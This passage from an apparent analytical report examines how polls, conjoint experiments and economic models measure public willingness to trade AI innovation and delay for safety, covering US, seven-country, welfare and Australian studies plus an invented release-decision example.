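1. If the choice is between the ban and no rules, the first two groups choose the ban. It gets 38 + 19 = 57 votes.
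2. If the choice is between the ban and guardrails, the 19 voters in the second group can have their first choice, so they leave the ban. It gets 38 votes.
3. If the choice is between guardrails and no rules, only the last group chooses no rules, which gets 6 votes.

In the real poll, between 15% and 22% were unsure in each pairing, so the other options got fewer votes than in the example.

Fixed rankings are enough to explain the drop, but some people may also have answered carelessly or changed their view as they read about the guardrails. The published percentages don't show how many people gave answers that fit a single ranking. The AI Policy Institute (2026) could count them, since its tables show that all 1,007 people answered each pairing.

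It is also unclear which guardrails won people over. In *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, the AI Policy Institute (2026) attributes the change to safety guardrails, but the option also promised transparency rules and job protections such as worker retraining. If the 19 voters in the example cared only about jobs, the drop would not measure concern for AI safety at all. Researchers could test the effect of each promise by varying it separately, as in randomized choice tasks.

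Questions that mention no alternative leave people to imagine one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61% of 1,320 adult citizens surveyed in June and July opposed a data centre near their home. That is close to the 57% who preferred a ban to an unregulated data centre. Perhaps many of Annenberg's respondents imagined a data centre without special rules. If so, a regulated one might face less opposition. Opposition had risen by 12 points in four months, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%, so views about data centres seem to depend on more than concern about AI regulation.

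A legislator who wants to know whether voters would accept a bill should ask them to choose between that bill and what would happen without it. If the realistic alternative to a ban is a law with safety standards, the fact that 63% preferred a ban to no regulation does not show that voters would choose the ban.

### How much slower, how much safer, and who pays

Even a poll that forces a choice between the right alternatives doesn't measure how much delay people would accept. Suppose 100 people answer Gallup's question and 80 choose safety rules. Of those 80, 25 would accept a delay of at most one month, 30 at most six months, and 25 at most three years. All 80 could support a law that delayed new models by two weeks, but only 25 would support one that delayed them by a year.

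The delay people will accept also depends on how much safer they expect AI to become. Of two respondents who care equally about safety, one may support Quinnipiac's independent standards because she thinks they would work well, while the other opposes them because she thinks they would be mostly paperwork. Pollsters can address this by stating the risks and delays in numbers.

The polls also leave unclear who would be worse off under new rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These respondents may not mind rules that reduce the companies' profits, but they might answer differently if the rules delayed a medical treatment or made a service they use more expensive.

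Some people may not see slower AI development as a drawback. Ron Theusch, a truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, so a delay could benefit him. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% want to stop or slow down and 86% support standards even if they slow development, so at least 63% hold both views. Some of them may still regret the lost progress, since they may want to slow down only for safety. But supporting standards "even if it slows down AI development" doesn't require them to accept anything they oppose.

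A better question would name a loss that the respondent cares about. Quinnipiac came closer with another question, on which 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead on innovation, according to Elbalad News. In the same poll, 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. At least half the respondents must have held both views, so they put safety ahead of something they valued. This is stronger evidence than the 86% that people would make sacrifices for safety, although it doesn't show how much of the lead they would give up.

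### Question order, agreement and knowledge

Earlier questions can influence later answers. Fox News warns in the notes to one of its polls that question wording and order can affect results, in addition to sampling error. The AI Policy Institute's survey could be an example, if the institute asked its questions in the published order. The first question on oversight got the lowest support, 59%, while the one with the highest, 78%, came after people had read about bioweapons, nuclear attacks and a "serious risk of losing control". The institute also didn't ask whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI until question 24, so the result, 56% more concerned to 18% more excited, may partly reflect the previous 13 questions.

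Other details suggest that question order did not have a large effect. Support fell from 69% to 62% between questions 14 and 16 instead of rising steadily. The institute says it used a neutral order, and Gallup and Quinnipiac found large majorities for safety with different questionnaires. Order is therefore more likely to have changed the size of the majorities than their direction. Pollsters could test this by randomizing the order, or by giving each question to a different random half of the sample. The institute says it split the sample for several topics, but not for the six pairings above, so people who were asked about guardrails for data centres had already seen the unregulated version.

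Agreement bias, which may also have raised scores in the experts' survey on thresholds, is a more serious problem for some questions. The institute's three agree-or-disagree statements got the highest support in the survey, between 82% and 86%. For example, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The temporary ban would also stop development until there is proof of safety, but only 63% chose it over no regulation, and only 21% chose it over standards. The ban would apply to AI "more powerful than today's systems", not just AI "smarter than humans", which explains some of the gap. The rest may come from people's tendency to agree and from the lack of an alternative policy in the agree-or-disagree question.

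Industry groups can benefit from the same format. TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, asked whether a single national standard for AI development is important so that companies have clear rules and the country stays competitive, and 69% agreed. The statement includes two attractive reasons for the policy, and someone who likes the reasons may agree without thinking much about the policy. The institute's statement on losing control has a similar flaw, because the institute asserted that the risk is serious and then asked whether Congress should address it.

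Forced choices largely avoid agreement bias, because agreeing with one side means rejecting the other. This is a good reason to trust the institute's paired choices more than the 86% support it found for an "off switch". That figure came from a statement that included no downside and did not explain how the switch would work.

Critics can also object that most people know too little about AI for their answers to matter. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 70% call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, but this is their own assessment. Using a chatbot teaches people little about the risks of frontier models, and few voters could say whether a government review would take two weeks or a year.

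This objection is strongest against questions about particular policies. A voter who doesn't know how a safety review works can't judge how well it would reduce risk, but she can still say how much delay she would accept for a given reduction, because that depends mostly on her values. The polls combine both judgements, so their results don't show whether a voter who opposes a review dislikes delay or doubts that the review would work.

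Pollsters can also inform people before asking for their views. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) describes both the benefits of AI and the concerns about it in its questionnaire. This briefing gives people more information than a single sentence would, but it can also influence their views. It describes some of the concerns as "long term or hypothetical", which may make them seem less urgent, and adds that people who develop AI share such worries, which may make them more convincing.

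## Choice experiments on safety and innovation

Pollsters usually describe a choice in one fixed wording, so they can't tell which part of the choice people responded to. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate the effect of each feature separately. One such experiment asked people in seven countries about AI regulation. Another asked how many extra errors people would accept from AI in return for faster welfare decisions, and only the second produced a trade-off rate.

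### How a conjoint experiment works

1. The researchers choose a few features and give each at least two possible values, called levels. The purpose of a regulation could be a feature, with safety and innovation as its levels.
2. A computer builds packages by picking a level of each feature at random.
3. Each respondent sees two packages side by side, picks one, and repeats this with new pairs.
4. For each level, the researchers calculate how often people chose the packages that included it. This share is the level's marginal mean.

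People choose one package from every pair, so a level that doesn't affect their choices has a marginal mean of about 50%. Random assignment makes packages for safety resemble packages for innovation in every other respect, on average. If people choose the safety packages more often, the packages' purpose must be the reason.

Here is an invented example with six pairs.

| Pair | Package A | Package B | Choice |
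|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety, government | Innovation, firms | A |
| 2 | Innovation, government | Safety, firms | B |
| 3 | Safety, government | Safety, firms | A |
| 4 | Innovation, firms | Innovation, government | B |
| 5 | Safety, firms | Innovation, firms | A |
| 6 | Innovation, government | Safety, government | A |

Safety appears in six packages, and people chose four of them, so its marginal mean is 67%. Innovation also appears in six, and people chose two of them, so its marginal mean is 33%. The gap is 33 percentage points before rounding the means.

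This gap understates how often safety beat innovation. Both packages in pair 3 are for safety and both in pair 4 are for innovation, so these pairs only pull the marginal means towards 50%. In the other four pairs, safety won three times out of four. In general,

gap = d × (2p − 1)

where d is the share of pairs in which the two packages differ on the feature and p is how often safety wins those pairs. Here that is 4/6 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.33.

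Many researchers report the average marginal component effect instead. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that people choose a package when one feature changes from a baseline level to another. When a feature has two levels, the effect is the same size as the gap between their marginal means. When it has three or more, Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019) show in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* that the effect can mislead anyone who compares groups. If people in two countries differ only in how much they like the baseline, they will also seem to disagree about every other level. Marginal means avoid this problem because they don't need a baseline.

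### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults, which the survey company Dynata ran in December 2025. The proposals had three features:

- the regulation would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- either "government authorities" or "technology firms" would develop it
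- it would apply at either the "national level" or the "international level".

Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set, they read a short description of the benefits and risks. They also rated every proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

People chose proposals for safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. They favored government over firms, and international over national rules, by only about 3 points each. The two proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, so by the formula above, people chose the safety proposal in roughly 61% of the pairs in which the purposes differed.

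The preference for safety was similar in all three domains (12.1 points in the workplace, 11.8 in policing and 13.7 in warfare) but varied far more between countries. In the table, a negative number means that people preferred the other option.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
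| US | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |

US respondents chose the safety proposal in about 65% of the pairs where the two proposals had different purposes, while 80% of American respondents to Gallup's forced-choice question chose safety rules. The difference may come partly from the wording and partly from the proposals' other two features, which gave people reasons to pick a proposal whose purpose they liked less.

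China's gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese respondents had no preference on average, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The supplement shows that India's gap also fell just short of significance. China's estimate is fairly precise, and the true gap is probably below 3 points, but India's could plausibly be as high as 6.

Chinese respondents may care about the choice even if the average gap is small. As *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) explains, a feature can have a weak average effect and still influence many choices. If half of the Chinese respondents strongly preferred safety and the other half strongly preferred innovation, the average gap would be close to zero.

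People who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity. This could happen even if everyone had the same trade-off rate, because safety rules prevent more harm if AI is more dangerous. Some of the variation between countries may therefore reflect different beliefs about AI rather than different values. Chinese respondents were more optimistic about AI than respondents in the other six countries.

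Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among the elite. This comparison was exploratory, and country differences may explain part of the gap. People with a high income made up 48% of the sample in India and 35% in China, compared with 13% in Germany and the US. The elite group therefore probably includes many people from India and China, the two countries with the weakest preference for safety, and Lundgren and Tallberg don't report adjusting for this.

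### Checks on the quality of the answers

Respondents had to pass an unusually demanding attention check. It looked like a question about where they got their news, but the instructions in its text were to select only radio and TikTok. About 61% passed, ranging from 47% in India to 72% in South Africa.

The low pass rate probably had little effect on the results. If the 39% who failed had chosen proposals at random, the overall gap of 12 points would have been about 20 points among those who passed. But Lundgren and Tallberg found only slightly stronger preferences in that group, so most of the people who failed must have paid some attention to the proposals.

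Respondents also favoured whichever proposal came first, choosing it 55.8% of the time. This doesn't bias the comparison between safety and innovation, because each was equally likely to come first.

The weighting is a bigger problem in some countries. Few people with little formal education answered in India, South Africa and the UK, so Dynata gave some respondents more than 16 times the average weight. A few unusual answers could then shift a country's result, which is why India's estimate is so imprecise. Without weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both India and China. The claim that a particular country has no clear preference therefore depends on the weighting, although the overall preference for safety does not.

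### Labels without quantities

The experiment shows which purpose people preferred and how much it affected their choices compared with the other features. It can't measure how much innovation anyone would give up for safety, because respondents never learned how much safer or less innovative a proposal would make AI.

Two countries could have the same 12-point gap even if people in one would accept far longer delays than people in the other. A larger gap would mean that more people preferred safety or chose it more consistently, but not necessarily that they would sacrifice more for it.

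The relative strength of the features also depends on the levels chosen for each. Purpose mattered about four times as much as who makes the rules, but that ratio would probably shrink if the level "technology firms" were replaced with "a firm that recently leaked its users' data".

Safety and innovation were also two levels of the same feature, so no proposal could offer some of each. To measure a trade-off rate, researchers would have to make them separate features with stated amounts, such as a delay of 0, 6 or 12 months and a risk of 1%, 2% or 3%. If removing one percentage point of risk made people 9 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, and each month of delay made them 1.5 percentage points less likely, the rate would be 9 / 1.5 = 6 months of delay per percentage point of risk removed.

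### Speed and errors in welfare decisions

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the US and UK about AI that decides welfare applications faster than public servants but wrongly rejects more of them. They specified the size of both the speed gain and the increase in wrongful rejections.

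In the first two studies, participants saw one combination of speed and errors at a time and answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the third, a conjoint experiment, participants chose between two AI programs 30 times. The rates in the table come from the roughly half of participants who answered from their own perspective.

| Study | Normal wait | Time saved by the AI | Extra false rejections | Extra false rejections accepted |
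|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, February 2022 | 8 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks | 5% to 30% | 2.4 points per week saved |
| UK, September 2022 | 4 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks | 0% to 20% | 5 points per week saved |
| US, December 2024 | 40 working days | 0% to 50% | 0% to 50% | 0.2 points per 1% of time saved |

Readers can reproduce the first rate from the published results. Speed had a standardised effect of 0.19 and errors one of 0.40, ignoring the sign. Dividing each by the standard deviation of the values shown, 1.7 weeks and 8.5 points, gives the effect of one week and one point:

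(0.19 / 1.7) / (0.40 / 8.5) ≈ 2.4 points per week

A week was a quarter of the normal wait in the UK study but only an eighth in the American one, which may explain why the British seem to value a week twice as much as the Americans. Per 1% of the wait, the rates are 5/25 = 0.20 in the UK and 2.4/12.5 = 0.19 in the US, both close to the rate in the third study. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the studies differed in other ways. But if people do judge time savings as a proportion of the wait, a rate in weeks would not apply to a system with a different normal wait.

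The numbers were also ambiguous. "5% more false rejections" could mean a rise from 30% to 35%, or from 30% to 31.5%. In the conjoint experiment, Dong and colleagues also showed the actual rejection rate, which made clear that they meant a proportional increase. On that reading, respondents would accept about 0.75 percentage points more false rejections to save one of eight weeks. An official who read the earlier American result as 2.4 percentage points would allow about three times as many additional false rejections.

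A trade-off rate also doesn't show whether people want the AI at all. British participants slightly preferred a public servant to an AI that was exactly as fast and accurate, with an average answer of 45.4 out of 100. The rate is therefore more useful for choosing between two AI systems than for deciding whether to replace people with one.

### What claimants wanted and what others thought they wanted

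Welfare claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide, by 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the US and 5.7 in the UK. The conjoint experiment suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about speed. Claimants gave errors about 9% less weight than non-claimants did, but they gave speed about 51% less weight, even though they are the ones waiting for the money.

Dong and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. In the first American study, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points, slightly more than the real difference between the groups. On average, non-claimants seem to have assumed that claimants thought as they did. Claimants were not much more accurate, underestimating non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

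In the UK, participants earned £0.03 for each prediction within 5 points of the other group's average. With this incentive, claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant, but non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points. Having claimed other benefits or knowing a claimant did not make predictions noticeably more accurate.

Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse. The British study supports this well, but the conjoint experiment supports it less strongly. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed and errors, but claimants were also off by about 8 points on how much non-claimants cared about errors. The safer conclusion is that officials should ask the people affected instead of guessing, however they then weigh each group's priorities.

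### Are current rules misaligned with public preferences?

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". They describe the American approach as combining innovation, self-regulation by firms and national rules, and people across the seven countries liked this combination least. The EU's approach comes closest to what people preferred, and China's is in between.

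The claim is most convincing for the United States, where people preferred safety to innovation by 16.8 points. But Americans only slightly preferred government to firms and had no clear preference between national and international rules, so the mismatch is mostly about whether safety or innovation should come first. The description also fits federal policy better than American law as a whole, since California already has a law on catastrophic AI risk.

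For China, the claim depends on whether citizen demand means the seven-country average or the preferences of Chinese respondents. China's approach differs from the average partly because it is national, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules. They also strongly preferred government control, which China has, and barely favoured safety over innovation. China's approach therefore matches its own citizens' answers fairly well.

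Misalignment would also require current rules to provide less safety than people want once they know what they would have to give up for more. Labels such as "safety" and "pro-innovation" can't show whether this is the case. Suppose a government describes its policy as pro-innovation but requires three months of safety testing, and most citizens would be satisfied with two. They might choose "safety" in the experiment and still find the policy too strict. Citizens could also find the rules too lax under a government that talks about safety but requires almost nothing.

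Across all seven countries, the least popular combination scored about 4.5 out of 7, where 4 is neutral, and the most popular scored about 4.8. People consistently preferred some proposals to others, but on average they mildly supported all of them, so the ratings don't suggest strong opposition to the American model either.

The results may not apply to the most powerful models either. Respondents compared rules for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and someone who puts safety first in those settings may have no view on how long a company should delay a new model.

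## Australians asked how much delay and risk they would accept

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) asked the public about specific amounts of delay and risk. University of Queensland psychologist Michael Noetel and his team surveyed 933 Australians and compiled their technical report in November 2025, according to the university's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) gives the main results.

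| What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|
| A 10-year delay in advanced AI that cuts catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| A 50-year delay | A majority would support it |
| A 1% catastrophic risk in return for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | About half would refuse |
| How safe AI should be | 94% expect it to be at least as safe as commercial aviation |
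| Whether government should put managing risks or driving innovation first | 72% chose managing risks |

Noetel's article summarises the questions instead of quoting them. It doesn't specify whether the 50-year delay would bring the same reduction in risk or what respondents understood by a catastrophe, both of which affect what the answers imply.

More people supported the 10-year delay than put risks ahead of innovation in general, so at least 8% supported the delay without choosing risk management. They may have thought a tenfold cut in risk was worth ten years, or they may have found it easier to support a proposal than to choose between two priorities.

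### Turning the answers into trade-off rates

A 10-year delay that removes 4.5 percentage points of risk averages about 27 months of delay per point, so anyone who supports it would accept at least 27 months per point. If the 50-year delay also removed 4.5 points, the median respondent would accept at least 133 months per point, and perhaps much more, since the article reports no question about a longer delay.

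These rates are far higher than anything the companies have proposed. At 133 months per point, Anthropic's six-week delay would be worthwhile if it removed about 0.01 percentage points of risk, or 1 in 10,000. A two-year slowdown would need to remove only 0.18 points.

But the rates are averages over a whole package. If the first two years of the 10-year delay cut the risk by 4 points and the other eight cut it by only half a point, those eight years would average 16 years of delay per point. Someone who supported the whole package might then still prefer a two-year delay.

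People may also have responded to the tenfold cut in risk rather than the 4.5-point drop. Someone who would wait ten years for any tenfold cut would wait just as long to lower a risk from 0.05% to 0.005%, which removes a hundredth as much risk. The rate of 27 months per point would then be useless for predicting that person's view of other proposals. Respondents in the welfare experiments may also have judged time savings proportionally.

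It's also unclear what respondents thought they would lose by waiting. If advanced AI raised economic growth from 2% to 2.5% a year, ten years without it would leave incomes about 5% lower. If it raised growth to 10%, incomes would be about 53% lower. A 60-year-old who accepts a 50-year delay is probably giving up advanced AI for the rest of her life, so she would lose nothing more from a 100-year delay. Her answer shows that she would forgo the technology, but dividing 50 years by 4.5 points doesn't measure how she values each year.

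The meaning of "catastrophic" matters even more. In the Delphi study of 24 risks, on which Noetel also worked, more than a million deaths counted as a catastrophe. Forecasters often use the word for the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Removing 4.5 points of risk would prevent 45,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe killed a million people, and 36 million if it killed 800 million. Two respondents who gave the same answer could therefore differ by a factor of 800 in the delay they would accept per expected death prevented.

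### A 1% risk in return for 20 more years

The answers to the life-extension question are harder to reconcile with self-interest. Suppose a woman expects to live for another 40 years, and a catastrophe would kill her immediately. If she accepts the offer, she has a 99% chance of living for 60 years, which gives her 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 expected years, 19.4 more than if she refuses.

More generally, someone with L years left who could gain G more would live longer on average by accepting any risk p for which

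p < G / (L + G)

For this woman, the limit is 20/60, or about 33%. It would be 25% for someone with 60 years left and 67% for someone with 10. About half the respondents refused a risk far below any of these limits, even though the offer also included a solution to climate change.

One possible reason is concern for future generations. Giving 20 more years to each of 8 billion people adds 160 billion years of life. If humanity would otherwise keep that population for 2,000 years, people would live 16 trillion years in total, and a 1% risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 160 billion. So someone who counts future people equally, and expects humanity to last much longer than 2,000 years, has good reason to refuse. This reason depends on the catastrophe being extinction. If the catastrophe instead killed a million people, a 1% risk would mean 10,000 expected deaths, which is tiny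 compared with the benefit.

Others may have doubted both the promised benefit and the stated risk. Doubting the benefit alone is not enough to explain a self-interested refusal, because the woman with 40 years left should accept a true 1% risk even if she thinks she has only a 3% chance of getting the extra 20 years. But if she thinks that chance is 10% , she expects to gain two years, and the highest risk worth taking falls to about 5%. She would then refuse if she suspected that the true risk was 6%. This suspicion is plausible, since only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

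Some people may refuse to trade at all. Psychologists call the things people won't exchange for any amount of something else "protected values". A respondent may also think nobody has the right to impose a risk of death on people who haven't consented, even if most of them would benefit. She might accept the same gamble if she were the only person at risk.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people who refuse a few more questions.

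| Follow-up question | What it would suggest if the person now accepts |
|---|---|
| What if the 1% risk applied only to you? | She objected to endangering other people |
| What if you were sure that the risk was 1% and the benefits were real? | She didn't believe the original offer |
| What if the risk were 1 in 10 million? | She is willing to trade, but only at a much lower risk |

Someone who still refused in all three cases would probably have a protected value, so no trade-off rate would describe her preference. Assigning her an extremely high rate would predict the same vote on this offer but misrepresent her preference.

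Noetel concludes that even the lowest expert estimates, around 2%, far exceed what the public will tolerate. This conclusion is too strong, because about half the respondents did not refuse a 1% risk. The public may be deeply divided, and the refusals at 1% don't show how many people would tolerate 2% for the same benefits.

### Would different numbers have produced different answers?

Survey respondents often react to the kind of thing at stake but much less to the amount of it, which economists call scope insensitivity. In an American study, Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The implied value of each bird was therefore four cents when 2,000 were at stake and about a twentieth of a cent when 200,000 were.

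The same problem could invalidate the trade-off rates from SARA. If 80% would also support a 10-year delay that reduced risk by only 0.45 points, the implied rate would be 267 months per point instead of 27. Support fell between the 10-year and 50-year delays, which suggests that people paid some attention to time. But if the same people saw both delays, the contrast could have made them adjust their answers. The fall also doesn't measure their sensitivity to risk.

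A better test would assign each respondent at random to one of four versions.

| | Risk falls from 5% to 0.5% | Risk falls from 5% to 4.55% |
|---|---|---|
| **10-year delay** | Group A | Group B |
| **50-year delay** | Group C | Group D |

If people care about the amount of risk, support should be clearly higher in A than in B, and in C than in D. If support barely differs, researchers shouldn't calculate a rate from any of the answers. Asking about more delays and reductions would show where support falls below half.

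Another distortion is that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, according to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for losses, a 1% risk counts about as much as a 4% risk would if taken at face value, and the drop from 5% to 0.5% counts as about 8.6 points instead of 4.5. This could roughly halve the delay people would accept per point of perceived risk. Overweighting can't explain the refusals in the life-extension question by itself, because 4% is still far below 33%.

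The answers about aviation also suggest that many people didn't connect the safety standard with a number. Most respondents may have taken "as safe as flying" to mean "very safe". If 94% want at least aviation-level safety and about half don't refuse a 1% catastrophic risk, at least 44% must hold both views. Yet a 1% chance of killing 800 million people means 8 million expected deaths, while commercial flights kill about 150 people a year.

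Respondents could also have anchored on the researchers' figures, using them as a starting point for their own judgement. Someone with no view on how long to delay AI may infer from the question that ten years is reasonable. Asking some people about one year first and others about 50 would show how much the first figure affects the answers.

Finally, it is easy to support a 10-year delay on a questionnaire because nobody has to wait. As with the polls, people might answer differently if the question named something they would lose. Noetel is publicly committed to reducing such risks and chairs Effective Altruism Australia, which directs money to charities, according to the University of Queensland's *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*. This is a good reason for someone with different views to repeat the survey, though it is not evidence of bias in the results.

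### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation by expert forecasters' estimates, and 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates. His article doesn't show the calculation, but results from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament give similar figures.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that AI experts in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. The superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put it near 0.4%. They put the chance of any AI catastrophe, including one that killed a tenth of humanity, at about 2%.

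1. A 0.4% chance that 8 billion people die is 32 million expected deaths.
2. The remaining 1.6% chance that at least 800 million die adds about 13 million.
3. Spread over 75 years, the total of 45 million is about 600,000 deaths a year.
4. That is 4,000 times aviation's 150 deaths a year.

With the AI experts' estimates of 3% for extinction and 12% for any catastrophe, the same steps give about 28,000.

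On this reading, both sides of the comparison use expected deaths per year, but the airline figure comes from a long record of flights and crashes, while the AI figure comes from forecasts of an event that has never happened. The forecasters thought there was about a 98% chance of no such catastrophe by 2100 and a small chance of an enormous one. Noetel's comparison of the AI risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day is therefore an average, not a forecast of steady deaths.

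The ratio also depends on the denominator. Aviation's risk of 1 in 30 million is per flight. If people used AI, hypothetically, 5 billion times a day, 600,000 deaths a year would mean a risk of about 1 in 3 million per use, only ten times that of a flight. Deaths per year are still the better measure for a government, because an AI catastrophe could kill people who never use AI. But respondents may have thought about risk per flight, as passengers do when they consider the safety of their next flight.

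Even if the forecasts were a hundred times too high, AI would still cause 40 times as many expected deaths as aviation. The conclusion that AI falls short of aviation's safety record therefore depends much less on the forecasts' accuracy than the figure of 4,000 does. But it doesn't show that AI must be as safe as aviation before its benefits justify its risks, since the 94% did not have to give up anything for that level of safety.

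### Jones's model of growth and existential risk

Economists can approach the same trade-off from assumptions about what makes people better off, without asking anyone for an opinion. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the simpler of his models, a planner chooses how many years, T, to use AI. Each year of use makes people richer but adds a risk of extinction. After T years, the planner stops and society keeps its gains. The planner maximises

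W(T) = e^(−δT) · u(c₀ · e^(gT))

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the yearly growth in consumption, and c₀ is what the average person consumes today. The first term is the chance that humanity survives T years of AI, and u is how good life is at the consumption level reached by then.

Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

g > δ · v(c), where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

The term v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption usually matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying. So v(c) rises until the growth no longer justifies the danger.

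How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The usual formula for the utility of consumption c is u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ is 1, where ū is a constant that reflects the value of being alive. The table's assumptions are that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, the risk of extinction is 1% a year, and a year of life is currently worth six years of consumption.

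| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI use | Final consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Never stops | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |

For γ = 1, v(c) is 6 + gT, which reaches g/δ = 10 after 40 years. For γ = 2, setting c₀ to 1 gives v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 1.57 times today's. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, a planner with γ of 1 or more would never start, because g/δ would be 5, below v(c)'s current value of 6.

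*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a later economic model, uses the same range of γ and describes it as comfortably covering the reasonable empirical estimates. Within that range, the acceptable risk runs from 4% to near-certain extinction. When γ is above 1, even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount of wellbeing. With γ = 2 and the assumptions above, wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so nobody should accept more than a 1 in 7 chance of extinction, even for infinite consumption.

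*The Economics of p(doom)* also cautions that such models assume that the way an individual spreads consumption over time determines how much existential risk humanity should accept. Someone's savings may reveal how much she values being richer later, but they reveal little about whether she would risk everyone's lives for it. The equation makes the trade-off precise, but the result depends largely on the value chosen for γ.

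*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises Jones's work as showing that explosive growth outweighs existential risk only if γ is close to 1 or people expect large gains in life expectancy. Life expectancy matters because extra years don't lose value in the way that extra consumption does. In the life-extension question, if each year of life is equally good, the 33% limit is the same for every γ. So risk aversion about money can't explain why half of SARA's respondents refused. They must have had other reasons, such as concern for future people or distrust of the offer.

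Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument from longer lives much further. He counts only people alive now and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If survivors could expect to live about 1,400 years instead of 40, developing it would raise life expectancy at any risk of death below about 97%, because 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97. Bostrom does not treat 97% as an acceptable risk, because the calculation leaves out much else that matters, but he finds that high risks are often worth taking.

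The same reasoning can count against the 10-year delay that 80% of Australians supported. About 0.7% of Australians die each year, so roughly 7% of those now alive would die during the delay. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay would be expected to save 4.5% of existing lives, which is fewer than would be lost if AI could have prevented all the deaths during the delay. If AI could have prevented fewer than about two-thirds of those deaths, the delay would save more lives than it lost, even without counting people not yet born.

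## Choosing among options when people can only rank their priorities

Jones's formula requires someone to choose a value for risk aversion, but many decision-makers can give only a ranking, such as "safety matters more than capability". Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria. Some need exact weights, while others are designed to reach a decision from a ranking. The invented case below shows how much of the decision each kind can settle.

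### An invented release decision

The head of an AI company can release a finished model to everyone now, release it to everyone in six months with more safeguards, or give it only to a small group of vetted customers. Her staff score each option from 0 to 100 on safety and on capability.

| Option | Chance of a serious incident | Safety score | Loss of capability, in months of delay | Capability score |
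|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 4% | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Release later | 1.5% | 70 | 6 | 70 |
| Restricted release | 0.25% | 95 | 14 | 30 |

On the safety scale, 0 means a 5% chance of a serious incident and 100 means no chance. On the capability scale, 0 means a 20-month delay and 100 means no delay. Under a restricted release, the vetted customers would not have to wait, but the head considers this option as bad as making everyone wait 14 months, because most people would get nothing.

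If safety has weight w, capability has weight 1 − w, and the weighted sums are:

- release now: 20w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 80w
- release later: 70w + 70(1 − w) = 70
- restricted release: 95w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 65w

Immediate release is best if w is below 0.375, where 100 − 80w equals 70. Restricted release is best if w is above 0.615, where 30 + 65w equals 70. Between these limits, later release is best.

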